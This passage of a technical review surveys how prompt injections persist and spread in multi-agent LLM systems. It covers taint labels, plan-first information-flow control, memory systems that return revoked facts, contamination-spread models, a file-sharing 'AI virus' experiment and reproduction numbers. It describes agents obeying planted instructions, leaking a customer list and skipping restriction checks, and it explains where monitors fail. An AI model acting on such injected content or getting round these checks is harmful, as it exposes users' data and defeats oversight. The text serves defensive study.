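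Agents also read each other's entries by accident. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks saved different results under the same name, and one got the other's number when it looked up its own. It noticed the error, but it might not have noticed an altered note.

The experiment shows that agents readily read what they find in a store they believe is their own. No attacker took part, so it doesn't measure how often agents would obey a planted entry. If RTW-A's monitor doesn't cover that store, it can't label the entry or refuse the read, and the guarantee fails. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend keeping stores separate wherever sharing is not intended and recording who wrote each entry. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every transfer of information in an agent system, but they still list unlogged side channels as an open problem.

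#### Labels that don't last

Zha and Wang require labels to stay with the underlying file rather than its name, because an agent could otherwise remove a label by renaming the file. Labels are harder to preserve in summaries. Memory systems regularly merge older entries into shorter ones, and the new entry may keep a claim but lose the restrictions that came with its source. In a benchmark reported by Shah and Kathrotia, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each entry eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

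Labels also work only within the system that maintains them. Suppose an employee emails a tainted market report to a customer whose software can't read the label. If the customer also runs RTW-A and treats every outside document as untrusted, its agents will lose access to high-risk actions when they read the report. If it trusts documents from established suppliers, it will label the report as trusted even though it contains the planted instruction. The theorem's "any sequence of agents" therefore includes another organisation's agents only if that organisation applies the same rules.

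#### Clean starts

RTW-A treats files from a signed or verified baseline as clean. A company that installs it on agents that have been running for months may have no such baseline for their memory. If the company marks the existing entries as clean, any injected instruction among them becomes trusted, but if it marks them as tainted, the agents can't use that memory while they have access to high-risk actions.

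A context reset creates a similar problem, because it restores the actions an agent may take on the assumption that the old text is gone. Servers that run models often store the results of earlier processing to avoid repeating it. Shah and Kathrotia describe an audit of seven families of open models, in which an agent abandoned a line of work but the server kept the stored results from that work. These results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case.

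#### A human approval

The model can't clear its own taint, but a person can, by declaring the content safe or approving a particular action. The implemented rule lets a contaminated agent take high-risk actions with approval, so it is weaker than the rule in the proof, under which RTW-A refuses all such actions.

Suppose the Planner has read a planted note and asks a manager to approve a task that sends the customer list to an "auditor". If the manager approves it and the system clears the taint, the Publisher receives the attacker's request as trusted content and can use its full authority to carry it out. The attack can therefore succeed even if all four premises hold. The manager would be more likely to notice the attack if the approval screen showed that the task came from a web page, which the taint records should make possible.

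### What the evaluation measured

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of the three frameworks they had attacked, and it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. It refused to load tainted files, blocked changes to sealed configuration and rejected planted entries for long-term memory. It also stopped agents that had read an outside message from forwarding an injected instruction or saving it to a lasting file.

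They report that agents continued to handle requests, update memory and send messages normally. This would be an important advantage over the permission settings they had tested, none of which stopped both persistence and spread without also stopping normal work. But they don't give the number of attempts or the success rate for legitimate tasks, and they have postponed measuring delay until the frameworks' maintainers finish their fixes. Their results support the claim that RTW-A can stop these attacks but provide little basis for judging how much useful work agents can do under it.

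### When nearly everything is tainted

The main objection to taint rules is that the label soon reaches almost everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Summaries speed this up, because one untrusted message can taint a summary of fifty messages. In a company whose work depends on the web, a strict policy might leave no agent able to act on what the Reader finds.

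*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how the number of agents, their connections and their tools affect how much work labels block. Assigning sensitive tool calls to particular agents reduced this blocking, but even an ideal arrangement of agents could not reliably prevent it. The study concludes that systems also need ways to remove labels safely.

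#### Fresh contexts

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a main agent can avoid contamination by handing an untrusted page to a sub-agent with its own context. The sub-agent becomes less trusted as it reads, and the system restricts its tools accordingly. The main agent receives the result as a sealed, labelled value, so its own context stays clean.

When both systems enforced their security policies, the resulting system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, which fixes an agent's tool calls in advance. When neither did, it completed about 15% more. Fresh contexts preserve more work than a rule that taints the main agent with every read, but the Planner's own context still becomes tainted if it must open the sealed value to choose a task.

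#### Typed extraction

Typed extraction passes on only fixed fields, like the competitor, product and price in the Reader's notes. Zha and Wang accept it as a way to clear taint. It works well against planted instructions, because a number or a date can't contain one, but it doesn't protect against planted data.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. Typed extraction would accept the account number because it has the correct format and contains no instruction, and the agent would pay the attacker. Girrens and Wang therefore let a model extract fields from untrusted text but keep the low-trust label on the result.

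#### Planning before reading

The SPA system uses information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where data with each label can go. For every user request, a planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The model receives the request, the available tools and descriptions of saved results, but not the saved content or what the tools return, so an instruction hidden in either can't change the plan.

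The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, have an isolated model process text, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat a step for each item in a list. SPA checks the whole plan before it runs. Each value has a confidentiality level *c* and an integrity level *i*, which measures how far the system trusts it. If the levels form simple scales, a value made from two others receives the label

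(max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂))

Data derived from two sources is as secret as the more secret source and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. Steps inside a branch also inherit the label of the condition that selects the branch. Otherwise, untrusted data could determine whether a payment is made without appearing in the payment.

Each tool has a maximum confidentiality and a minimum integrity for its inputs, and SPA rejects the plan if any call would break either limit. Saved results keep their labels from one request to the next. For example, if an invoice is saved on Monday, the planner can see on Tuesday that it exists, but its account number still has low integrity. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before the tool sends any money.

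Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version of the same tasks spread over several requests:

| Test | Label check | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Attacks rarely succeeded even without the label check, probably because the planner never read the planted text. On AgentDojo, four of 949 attacks succeeded without the check and none succeeded with it, but the check also cut completed tasks by almost half. About 53% of runs with the check ended because the plan failed it, typically because a tool that required trusted input would have received outside content. On AgentDojo-MQ, two of the attacks counted as successful with the check on came from runs in which SPA had already rejected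 the plan.

This comparison may understate the check's value. The attack mostly planted instructions in tool results, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it barely tested delayed attacks such as the invoice. The completion rates also come from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and a stronger planner might complete more tasks. But even a stronger planner could not produce a plan that passes the check if the task requires an action the policy forbids.

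Hiding saved content from the planner reduced performance much less than the label check did. When an earlier request had saved the necessary result, the planner retrieved it using only its description in 95.4% of cases without the check and 89.9% with it. With the check off, letting the planner read saved content raised task completion on AgentDojo-MQ only from 62.5% to 65.9%. For the example company, this suggests that the Planner could often work from descriptions of the Reader's notes, and that forbidding later steps to act on what the notes contain would reduce performance more.

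Girrens and Wang propose reducing that drawback by labeling each field separately and setting separate requirements for each tool argument. The Publisher could then include untrusted market news in its weekly report, but the report's recipient would still have to come from a trusted source. This would prevent the theft, but an instruction could still spread through the report's text.

#### Asking a person only when necessary

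Some decisions will still need a person's approval, but not every tainted action does. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a system that protects private data by checking every outbound call. It asks the data's owner only after determining that the call needs a real authorisation decision. Its checker also receives every record that may have contributed to a message, so it can look for private information that the agent has paraphrased.

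*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites similar work that reduces approval requests by accounting for taint during planning. Systems can also replace the yes-or-no label with a graded score, so that content only slightly connected to an untrusted page is restricted less than the page itself.

### Memory systems that return revoked facts

A label protects an agent only if software checks it when the agent reads. Many memory systems keep an outdated fact and mark it as invalid, which preserves a history for audits. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five memory systems check such labels when an agent reads: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject.

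None of the five memory systems withheld revoked facts in every case. When the revocation appeared only in ordinary text, cognee, langmem and mem0 failed to record it. Zep marked some facts as revoked but didn't expose the mark to the application, so the application couldn't filter by it. Graphiti exposed the mark but still returned the revoked fact. When the researchers entered the revocation explicitly, cognee and langmem kept no revoked record, and mem0 withheld the revoked record by default.

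Shen and colleagues measured the consequences with Graphiti and with a version of mem0 whose filter they had turned off. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement in every scenario. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was 33.3% for GPT-5.5.

Most of the scenarios involved outdated company policies, with no attacker. In one that was closer to an injection, the revoked record was an instruction to grant someone access, and agents followed it in 115 of 180 trials. Marking a planted instruction as revoked may therefore not stop agents from following it.

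Telling agents to ignore outdated facts reduced the overall rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text they received showed which fact was outdated. Removing the marked records before the agent read them reduced it to zero. In a separate test with simulated tools, the rate at which agents tried to use a dangerous tool was 17.2% with or without a guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands, compared with 2.2% when the system filtered what agents read. However, the guardrail detected few of the dangerous actions, so this is weak evidence against well-chosen limits on tools.

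#### A guard at the point of reading

Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between an agent and its memory system. It first withholds any record the system has marked as revoked. Then, if two records contradict each other, it withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version inferred which record was older from the order of the results. On a system without dates, that version withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one and raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

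The guard performed the same as the ordinary filter when a revocation mark was available and outperformed it only when the mark was missing. On two configurations of mem0, with 810 trials each, the guard prevented every unsafe action, while the filter let through 5 and 24. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810 and caught 4 of 14 revoked records. It also withheld some valid information, including 6 of 15 current facts on one system. A planted instruction that contradicts no other record would pass unless someone had marked it as revoked.

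*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a more thorough check when an agent rejoins a team after an absence. Restoring all the agent's old memory brings back outdated items, while starting with an empty memory loses valid ones. TRACE compares each item with what has changed in the meantime, and checks whether it has a recorded source and whether the agent is authorised to use it. In one test with three models, it kept 92.6–98.3% of valid information and rejected 98.4–99.5% of outdated information. In another, it used about 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as simpler methods. TRACE is designed for outdated information, and a recorded source may still be dishonest.

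#### Decisions based on revoked facts

The same revoked fact can mislead several agents that share a memory. In another test, Shen and colleagues had one agent carry out a task, a second review which action the policy required, and a third plan the next request. All three queried the same Graphiti store with different questions. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too. Because the reviewer had received the same revoked policy, it could not act as an independent check. Filtering every agent's reads eliminated the unsafe actions, but filtering only one agent's reads would leave the others exposed.

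In another test, the filter stopped working reliably after an agent followed a revoked policy and saved its decision. The filter did not remove the new record because it was current. When the researchers stored the decision directly, later agents chose the unsafe action in 71.6–83.1% of runs despite the filter. With Graphiti's normal process, which discarded most of these records, the rate was 7.5–12.8%.

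RTW-A's taint rule covers this case in principle, because everything an agent writes after reading untrusted content inherits the label. Revocation would have to work the same way, so each saved decision would need a link to the records behind it. If the company discovers the planted web page a month later, it will need to withdraw the Reader's original note and find every task, summary and memory entry that agents derived from it.

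## Measuring how far untrusted content has spread

When the company discovers the planted web page a month late, it will want to know which agents to restrict first. A yes-or-no taint label is little help, because under Zha and Wang's rule a single exposed read of untrusted content fully contaminates an agent. After a month of web research, the Reader, the Planner and the Publisher would probably all have the same label.

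Researchers have tried two kinds of finer measurement. A graded score, such as 0.6 for the Publisher, is a prediction based on which agents read which other agents' output, calculated without inspecting any messages. To get a measured rate, researchers plant an instruction, let the agents work and count how many end up with it. Both measure where content has gone, but not what an agent could do with it. Capability-step exposure instead counts an agent's unnecessary permissions, regardless of what the agent has read.

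### Predicting taint from the network

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, calculate a graded score with their adversarial contamination propagation model (ACPM). Each agent *i* has a taint value *Tᵢ* from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully contaminated). At the start, agents that have taken in the attacker's content have the value 1 and all others have 0. At each step *t*, the model calculates the influence *Iᵢ* of the agents upstream, meaning those whose output agent *i* receives, and then updates the agent's taint:

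*Iᵢ*(*t*) = (average of *Tⱼ*(*t* − 1) over all upstream agents *j*)ᵖ

*Tᵢ*(*t*) = min[1, *Tᵢ*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *Tᵢ*(*t* − 1)) × *Iᵢ*(*t*)]

An exponent *p* above 1 shrinks weak influences more than strong ones. In the second equation, the agent keeps the taint it already has, and the influence contaminates a share of whatever is still clean. The calculation stops when a step contaminates no new agents.

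Suppose that the Planner works from the Reader's notes, which are fully tainted, and from a sales assistant's notes, which are clean. The average upstream taint is 0.5. With *p* = 1.4, the influence is 0.5 to the power 1.4, or about 0.38, at every step:

| Step | Taint before | Taint added | Taint after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 × 0.38 = 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24 | 0.61 |
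| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 × 0.38 = 0.15 | 0.76 |

The Planner's taint doubles between the first step and the third even if the Reader has written nothing new. The model counts each step as another exposure, so the taint of an agent that keeps one tainted neighbour approaches 1, however little that neighbour sends. This could be reasonable if the Planner rereads the same note every morning and might obey it each time, but it is harder to justify if the Planner read the note once and ignored it.

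Averaging also assumes that clean sources dilute tainted ones. If the Planner had nine clean sources besides the Reader, its taint after one step would be only 0.04. But its context would still contain the full planted text, and a model can follow an injected instruction even when only one of its ten sources is tainted. The equations also leave out recovery, how well a particular model resists injections, and what the messages contain.

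A graded score can distinguish between agents only when they have several sources, so in a simple chain it adds nothing to the yes-or-no label. If the Planner reads only the Reader's notes and the Publisher reads only the task file, the average at each link is 1, and both agents reach full taint as soon as the content could have reached them.

### How the predictions compare with observed spread

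Liang and colleagues tested the model on teams of GPT-4o agents in the framework Magentic-One, with five arrangements of who talks to whom. They averaged five runs and measured each agent's contamination as the similarity in meaning between its output and the injected instruction. In a tree, where messages branch out from a central agent, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Observed similarity | Predicted, *p* = 1.4 | Predicted, *p* = 1 |
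|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model ranks the agents roughly correctly, which is what Liang and colleagues mainly claim for it. Its predicted values are less reliable. For agent 5, it predicts 0.07 with one exponent and 0.50 with another, and the observed figure lies between them. Nothing in the network determines which exponent to use. In the chain, the model predicts 1.00 for every agent at any exponent, but the observed similarity fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.90.

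The comparison also depends on what the similarity score measures, since an agent that quotes the instruction to warn others could score higher than one that silently acts on it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a different graded model, which they designed for factual errors that spread through a team. Here *sᵢ* is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error, *β* is the chance that one upstream agent passes it on in a round, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it again:

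*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) × *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − product of (1 − *β* × *sⱼ*(*t*)) over all upstream agents *j*]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one upstream agent succeeds. A clean neighbour contributes a factor of 1 to the product, so nine clean sources give the Planner no protection from a contaminated tenth. This seems the safer assumption for injected instructions. Xie and colleagues also use a stricter test of adoption than similarity. The agent's output must state the error or rely on it, and an explicit rejection doesn't count.

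Their curves follow the observed spread closely, but they fitted *β* and *δ* to the data for each arrangement, so the match doesn't show that the equation can predict the spread. The fitted recovery rate was between 0 and 0.025, so agents that had adopted an error almost never dropped it.

The model also gives a threshold for early growth, *β* × *ρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* (the spectral radius of the network) measures how strongly the connections amplify a signal that circulates through them. This threshold can mislead in a team like the three-agent company, where content moves along a one-way chain. Nothing circulates in such a chain, so *ρ* is zero and the threshold isn't met, but an instruction can still travel from the Reader to the Publisher, which is enough for the theft.

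### T-Guard

Liang and colleagues built a prototype defence, T-Guard, on their contamination model. One component compares what a web page visibly shows with the agent's summary of it. If the two differ enough, a second component calculates taint across the network, and a third sets a restriction according to the result:

| Taint | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Block all the agent's operations |
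| Above 0.5, up to 0.8 | Allow only low-risk or read-only operations |
| 0.5 or less | Allow normal work and log it |

In tests on Magentic-One with GPT-4o, T-Guard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 48.4% to 5.2%, a reduction of about 89%. Its 94.8% blocking rate counts all failed attacks, including those that would have failed without T-Guard. It did best in a densely connected mesh, where 2.6% of attacks succeeded, and worst in a ring, where 8.2% did.

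The tests don't show how much of this came from the taint score. The page comparison alone detected about 94% of injections and falsely flagged about 3.6% of harmless content, and it runs before any score exists. An attack it missed would leave every agent's taint at zero.

The prototype also uses a simpler update than the published equations. It drops the exponent and multiplies each step's addition by 0.05, for up to 100 steps. With one fully tainted and one clean neighbour, both held fixed, an agent would have a taint of 0.07 after three steps, which allows normal work. After 100 steps its taint would be 0.92 and everything would be blocked, even though it had received nothing in between. Whether an agent is blocked therefore depends heavily on how many steps the program runs.

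Enforcement is also a weak point because it relies on each agent to look up the current restriction in a shared file before it acts. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction might skip that step.

### An experiment with shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures spread directly, instead of predicting it, in 36 simulated workflows from offices and private life. Each workflow has 3 to 12 people who exchange files over 10 to 20 time steps. Every person has an assistant with its own workspace and persistent memory. The assistants can't message each other or see each other's memories, and they act only when their user asks them to read, write or edit a file.

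At the start, the only injected instruction was in one file. To spread, it had to enter an assistant's memory, reappear in a file that the assistant later wrote for some other purpose, and enter the memory of the next assistant to read that file. The researchers ran every workflow twice with each of four models. They had not used any of these workflows or attacker goals when preparing the attack.

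Infection is counted at two levels. An assistant is goal-infected if its memory preserves the attacker's goal, and fully infected if it also preserves enough of the instruction to pass it on. The infected fraction is the share of all assistants infected by the end of a run. Hop survival, *S*(*h*), is the share of runs in which the instruction reached hop *h* or further.

Two further measures are encounter, the probability that the next file a clean assistant reads is infected, and conversion, the probability that the assistant then adopts the injected goal. Access limits can reduce encounter because they determine which assistants can read which files, but conversion depends mainly on the model.

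#### Runs that end early

A workflow with 15 time steps may end while the instruction is still spreading. Assuming the spread had died out in all such runs would underestimate how far the instruction can travel. The researchers therefore treat a run as interrupted if every assistant is infected at the end, or if the run ends within three time steps of reaching its deepest hop. They chose three because 90% of successive hops came within three time steps of the previous one.

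For each hop *j*, let *nⱼ* be the number of runs that reached it and *dⱼ* the number that stopped there with time to spare. The corrected survival is

*S*(*h*) = *S*(1) × (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₕ₋₁/*n*ₕ₋₁)

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early. Suppose ten runs reach hop 2. Five continue to hop 3, two stop with time left and three run out of time. The raw continuation rate is 50%, and the corrected rate is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The corrected rate is somewhat too high because it counts the three interrupted runs as if they had continued. Leaving them out gives five of seven, or 71%.

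The per-hop continuation probability is the number of observed continuations divided by the number of continuations plus genuine stops. Any other stops are left out. The calculation assumes that the chance of continuing is the same at every hop.

#### What the researchers found

The table gives the infected fraction for goal infection and for full infection. The other columns refer to goal infection.

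| Model | Goal-infected | Fully infected | Reached hop 2 | Reached hop 4 | Continuation per hop | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Small differences in continuation probability compound over several hops. At 0.71, half of the surviving chains end every two hops, and at 0.84, every four. At 0.98, losing half would take about 34 hops, far more than any of these workflows could contain. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 of 69 runs ended before the chain did, so its estimate relies heavily on the correction.

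Once an instruction was in an assistant's memory, it was almost never lost over 15 time steps. Most of the loss occurred when assistants wrote new files, because they reproduced the attacker's goal in only 69% of them. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 83–86% of files, and the other two models about half as often. As a result, clean assistants encountered an infected file in only 18–55% of their reads, depending on the model. The spread was limited more by how often clean assistants read infected files than by how often those reads infected them, which is encouraging for a defence that restricts reads and writes.

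Most of the attacker's goals were false beliefs or harmless preferences. In a separate set of runs, every goal was a security threat, such as weakening a safeguard, leaking data or falsifying a record, and these goals spread less. The goal-infected share fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 8% of its runs reached hop 4. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share fell only from 98% to 91%.

The main results also depend on a service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent it their drafts, and it restored the instruction to its complete form. A grant that limited outside connections to approved addresses would have prevented this. The researchers tested a version without the service on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In that test, the instruction fully infected 21% of assistants and reached hop 2 in 30% of runs. It faded mainly because assistants left it out of what they wrote. Blocking the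 service would therefore weaken such an attack considerably but not stop it.

Across the 36 workflows, the structure of the network did little to predict what fraction of assistants became infected, which bears directly on scores like ACPM. The researchers compared the infected fraction with group size, density of connections, number of readers per file and several other network features, and every correlation was between −0.05 and +0.07 when they pooled the four models. The networks were fairly similar, though, and the planted file could in principle reach every assistant in all of them, so larger differences in structure might still matter.

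### Reproduction numbers

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number *R* for the average number of others each infected individual infects. An outbreak tends to grow when *R* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. To estimate *R* for assistants, the researchers built three larger workflows with 30 people, 60 time steps and three planted files, and ran each once per model. They attributed each infection to the last suspect file the assistant had read beforehand.

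Agents infected in the first 15 steps infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, *R*, then fell below 1 for every model as fewer uninfected agents remained. The numbers also partly reflect the workflows, which the researchers designed so that an outbreak would neither die out at once nor trivially reach every agent.

If a defence blocks a share *b* of transmissions at random, each infected agent infects *R* × (1 − *b*) others on average. This is below 1 when

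*b* > 1 − 1/*R*

| Model | Early *R* | Share to block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 53% |
| All four pooled | 1.66 | 40% |

These seemingly modest targets rest on only 19 to 30 early infections per model. In the Kimi runs, one agent infected 19 others. Without that agent, *R* would be about 1.4 and the share to block about 29%.

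Getting *R* just below 1 can also allow serious harm. If *R* falls to 0.9, one infected agent still leads to an average of ten infections, including its own, before the chain dies out. The three-agent company would lose its customer list after three infections. *R* is more useful for judging whether an instruction could spread through hundreds of assistants than for protecting one valuable file.

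#### Uneven spreaders

The formula assumes that a defence is equally likely to block any transmission. In the larger workflows, however, 53% of infected agents infected no others, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Blocking everything this fifth sent would reduce the pooled *R* from 1.66 to about 0.5. Blocking only the other four-fifths' transmissions would reduce it to about 1.15, and the outbreak could still grow.

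Agents infected late have little time to infect others, which exaggerates the imbalance. Among agents infected by step 30, the top fifth caused 62% of transmissions. At that share, exempting them would leave *R* at about 1.03, still above 1.

A company might well exempt the largest spreaders from restrictions, because restricting an agent whose output everyone reads, such as the Planner, would interrupt the most work. In the experiment, the three largest spreaders were each the most-read agent in their run. Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance for factual errors in a team built with LangGraph. An error that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with an outlying agent reached only 9.7% of them. Targeting the largest spreaders is less effective when transmission is more even. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no agent infected more than three others, and the top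 fifth caused 49% of transmissions.

Transmissions are also linked when several agents read the same file. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Ending its author's write access at step 6 would have prevented none of the 14. Blocking reads at random would also work poorly if agents reread the file. If a filter blocks 40% of reads and an agent tries three times, at least one read gets through 94% of the time. Withdrawing the file would prevent all later infections from it.

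A file can also infect other agents after one agent resists it. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted file did not adopt the goal, but three others that read it later did. Those three and the agents downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections.

#### Numbers from other networks

A reproduction number from one network can't simply be applied to another. *AgentWorm* (2026) gives values from 2.0 to 4.2, which would require blocking 50–76% of transmissions to stop the spread. It multiplies each model's measured attack success rate by an assumed five contacts per cycle, so with two contacts the values would be 0.8 to 1.7. The threshold of 1/*p* contacts in *Mind Viruses* comes from the same calculation.

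*EVOMAL* (2026), which studies coding agents that save and reuse each other's code, treats all infected items as identical when it estimates the reproduction number. The uneven spread among the file-sharing assistants suggests this can be a poor approximation. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that repeated contacts and shared causes of failure also shift the threshold, and recommends estimating the reproduction number separately for each deployment. The three-agent company could do this by planting harmless test instructions in its own system.

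### Deciding what counts as spread

All these rates depend on a person or program deciding whether an agent has the planted content. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, another language model judged every saved memory and every file an agent wrote, and counted paraphrases as infected. A manual check of its labels found no errors. But the judge assessed only whether the agent had written the content during the current interaction. Of 54 memories that it labelled clean, 14 contained the entire injected instruction, left over from earlier. Such labels are suitable for counting new infections, but a monitor that used them to decide which agents are safe would clear some that were still infected.

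The researchers also tried a small classifier that checks memories for signs of injection. It flagged all 104 infected memories in the main test and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 legitimate memories that contained instructions, such as a user's standing rule to confirm totals before ordering. When the researchers had it check instead whether the instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, false alarms fell to 4 of 24. The original version missed four of five false beliefs that contained no instruction.

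Planted markers can show where data has spread without a judge. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed unique fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, then searched an agent's later tool calls for the same strings. They ran 147 tasks with five models, for 3,615 runs in total. Each run had a single agent and no attacker, so the study measures how readily ordinary work carries data from one place to another.

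Their most useful contribution is a correction for copying that the task required. An agent told to copy a whole project has to copy the keys in it, while one told to summarise the project does not. For GPT-5.4, the uncorrected rate was 25.6% of 351 runs:

| Task | Runs | Runs that carried a marker across |
|---|---|---|
| Required copying | 63 | 81.0% |
| Did not require copying | 288 | 13.5% |

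Only the 13.5% counts as a failure by the agent. This rate ranged from 11.5% to 41.3% across the five models. The distinction relies on judgement, but two outside annotators who had not seen the results agreed with each other on 138 of the 147 tasks.

A spread score for the three-agent company would need the same correction. The Reader can't report on a web page without passing on some of its content, and the Planner can't use the notes without doing the same, so a score that counted all derived text would rise with every useful report. The company needs to count only content that spread without serving the task, such as a request for the customer list in notes about competitors' prices.

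Exact matching has the opposite weakness to similarity scores, because it misses anything the agent rewords. When a model judge reviewed 150 runs in which Li and colleagues had found no marker, it flagged 8.0% for disclosing sensitive information in some other form. A planted instruction is more likely than a password to still work after rewording, because an agent can obey a paraphrased request. Marker counts would therefore probably underestimate the spread of instructions more than they underestimate credential leaks.

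Markers can also trigger a defence. In a pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Li and colleagues used a guard that searched for the known marker strings and removed marked values whenever the agent tried to write data from a browser elsewhere. Over 39 pairs of runs, the share in which a marker got across fell from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no clear change in task completion.

### Setting leases from a score

No tested system appears to use a score of how far untrusted content has spread to set the length or scope of a lease. T-Guard uses a spread score, but its restrictions have no expiry time or limit on uses. Other systems connect a score to temporary access, but they calculate the score from something else.

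AgentCap, which lowers an agent's trust score after refused or abnormal actions, is the closest of these, but the policy's author fixes how long each permission lasts. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 variations of the score's settings and found that AgentCap isolated an agent after 1 to 10 such actions, depending on the settings. However, a Reader that copies the attacker's request into its notes is using a valid permission normally, so its score would probably stay high while the instruction spread.

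Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, recalculate every permission at each step from checks on five aspects of an agent's trustworthiness, including its reliability and behaviour. Failures can count for more than successes. If each failure counts three times, the trust of an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and that of an agent that passes 30% settles at 0.13. A permission ends as soon as trust drops below the level it requires. In a simulation, an agent that stayed cooperative while its reliability collapsed lost its permissions within a few interactions. The simulation was purely numerical, with no language models, and it assumed that suitable checks exist.

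ACPM could supply the missing score, but the score could rise too late to prevent harm. In the earlier example, the Planner has a taint of 0.38 after one step. If the Publisher reads only the Planner's task file, its taint is 0.38 to the power 1.4, or about 0.26, at the second step and 0.63 at the third. An email lease set to end at a taint of 0.5 would still be active at the second step, when the Publisher could have read the attacker's request and sent the customer list.

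## Deciding what to grant and what the limits cost

Someone has to choose the taint level at which such a lease ends, and which files, tools and recipients it covers until then. A reference monitor can't correct a bad choice, because it enforces whatever policy it receives. If the Publisher's grant omits the folder with this week's report, the Publisher can't send the report. If the grant covers every file and any recipient, the monitor allows a call that sends the customer list to a thief.

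*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. A coding assistant using a common type of access token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but it wouldn't work if the next task were to fix a failing build.

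The right grant also depends on what the user has just asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. A Skill that reviews a repository may send its report to an outside server if the user asked for that, but not if the user wanted a local summary. In its tests, 6,590 of 68,312 published Skills did something a user's task had not authorised or did not need.

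Four methods of setting grants differ in who decides and in what an attacker can reach:

| Method | Who decides | What an injected instruction could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Written contract | A person, before the task starts | How the agent uses what the contract allows |
| Inference from the task | A model or a solver | Later updates, and the task itself if another agent wrote it |
| Human approval | The user, at each request | What the agent asks for and how it explains the request |
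| Request by the agent | The agent proposes, and software or a second model checks | The proposal, and any untrusted text the checker reads |

### Rules that people write

A contract like PORTICO's is hard to attack because a person finishes it before the agent reads anything hostile. But its limits also keep the agent from finishing some tasks, as happened with PORTICO. Someone also has to write a new contract for each kind of task.

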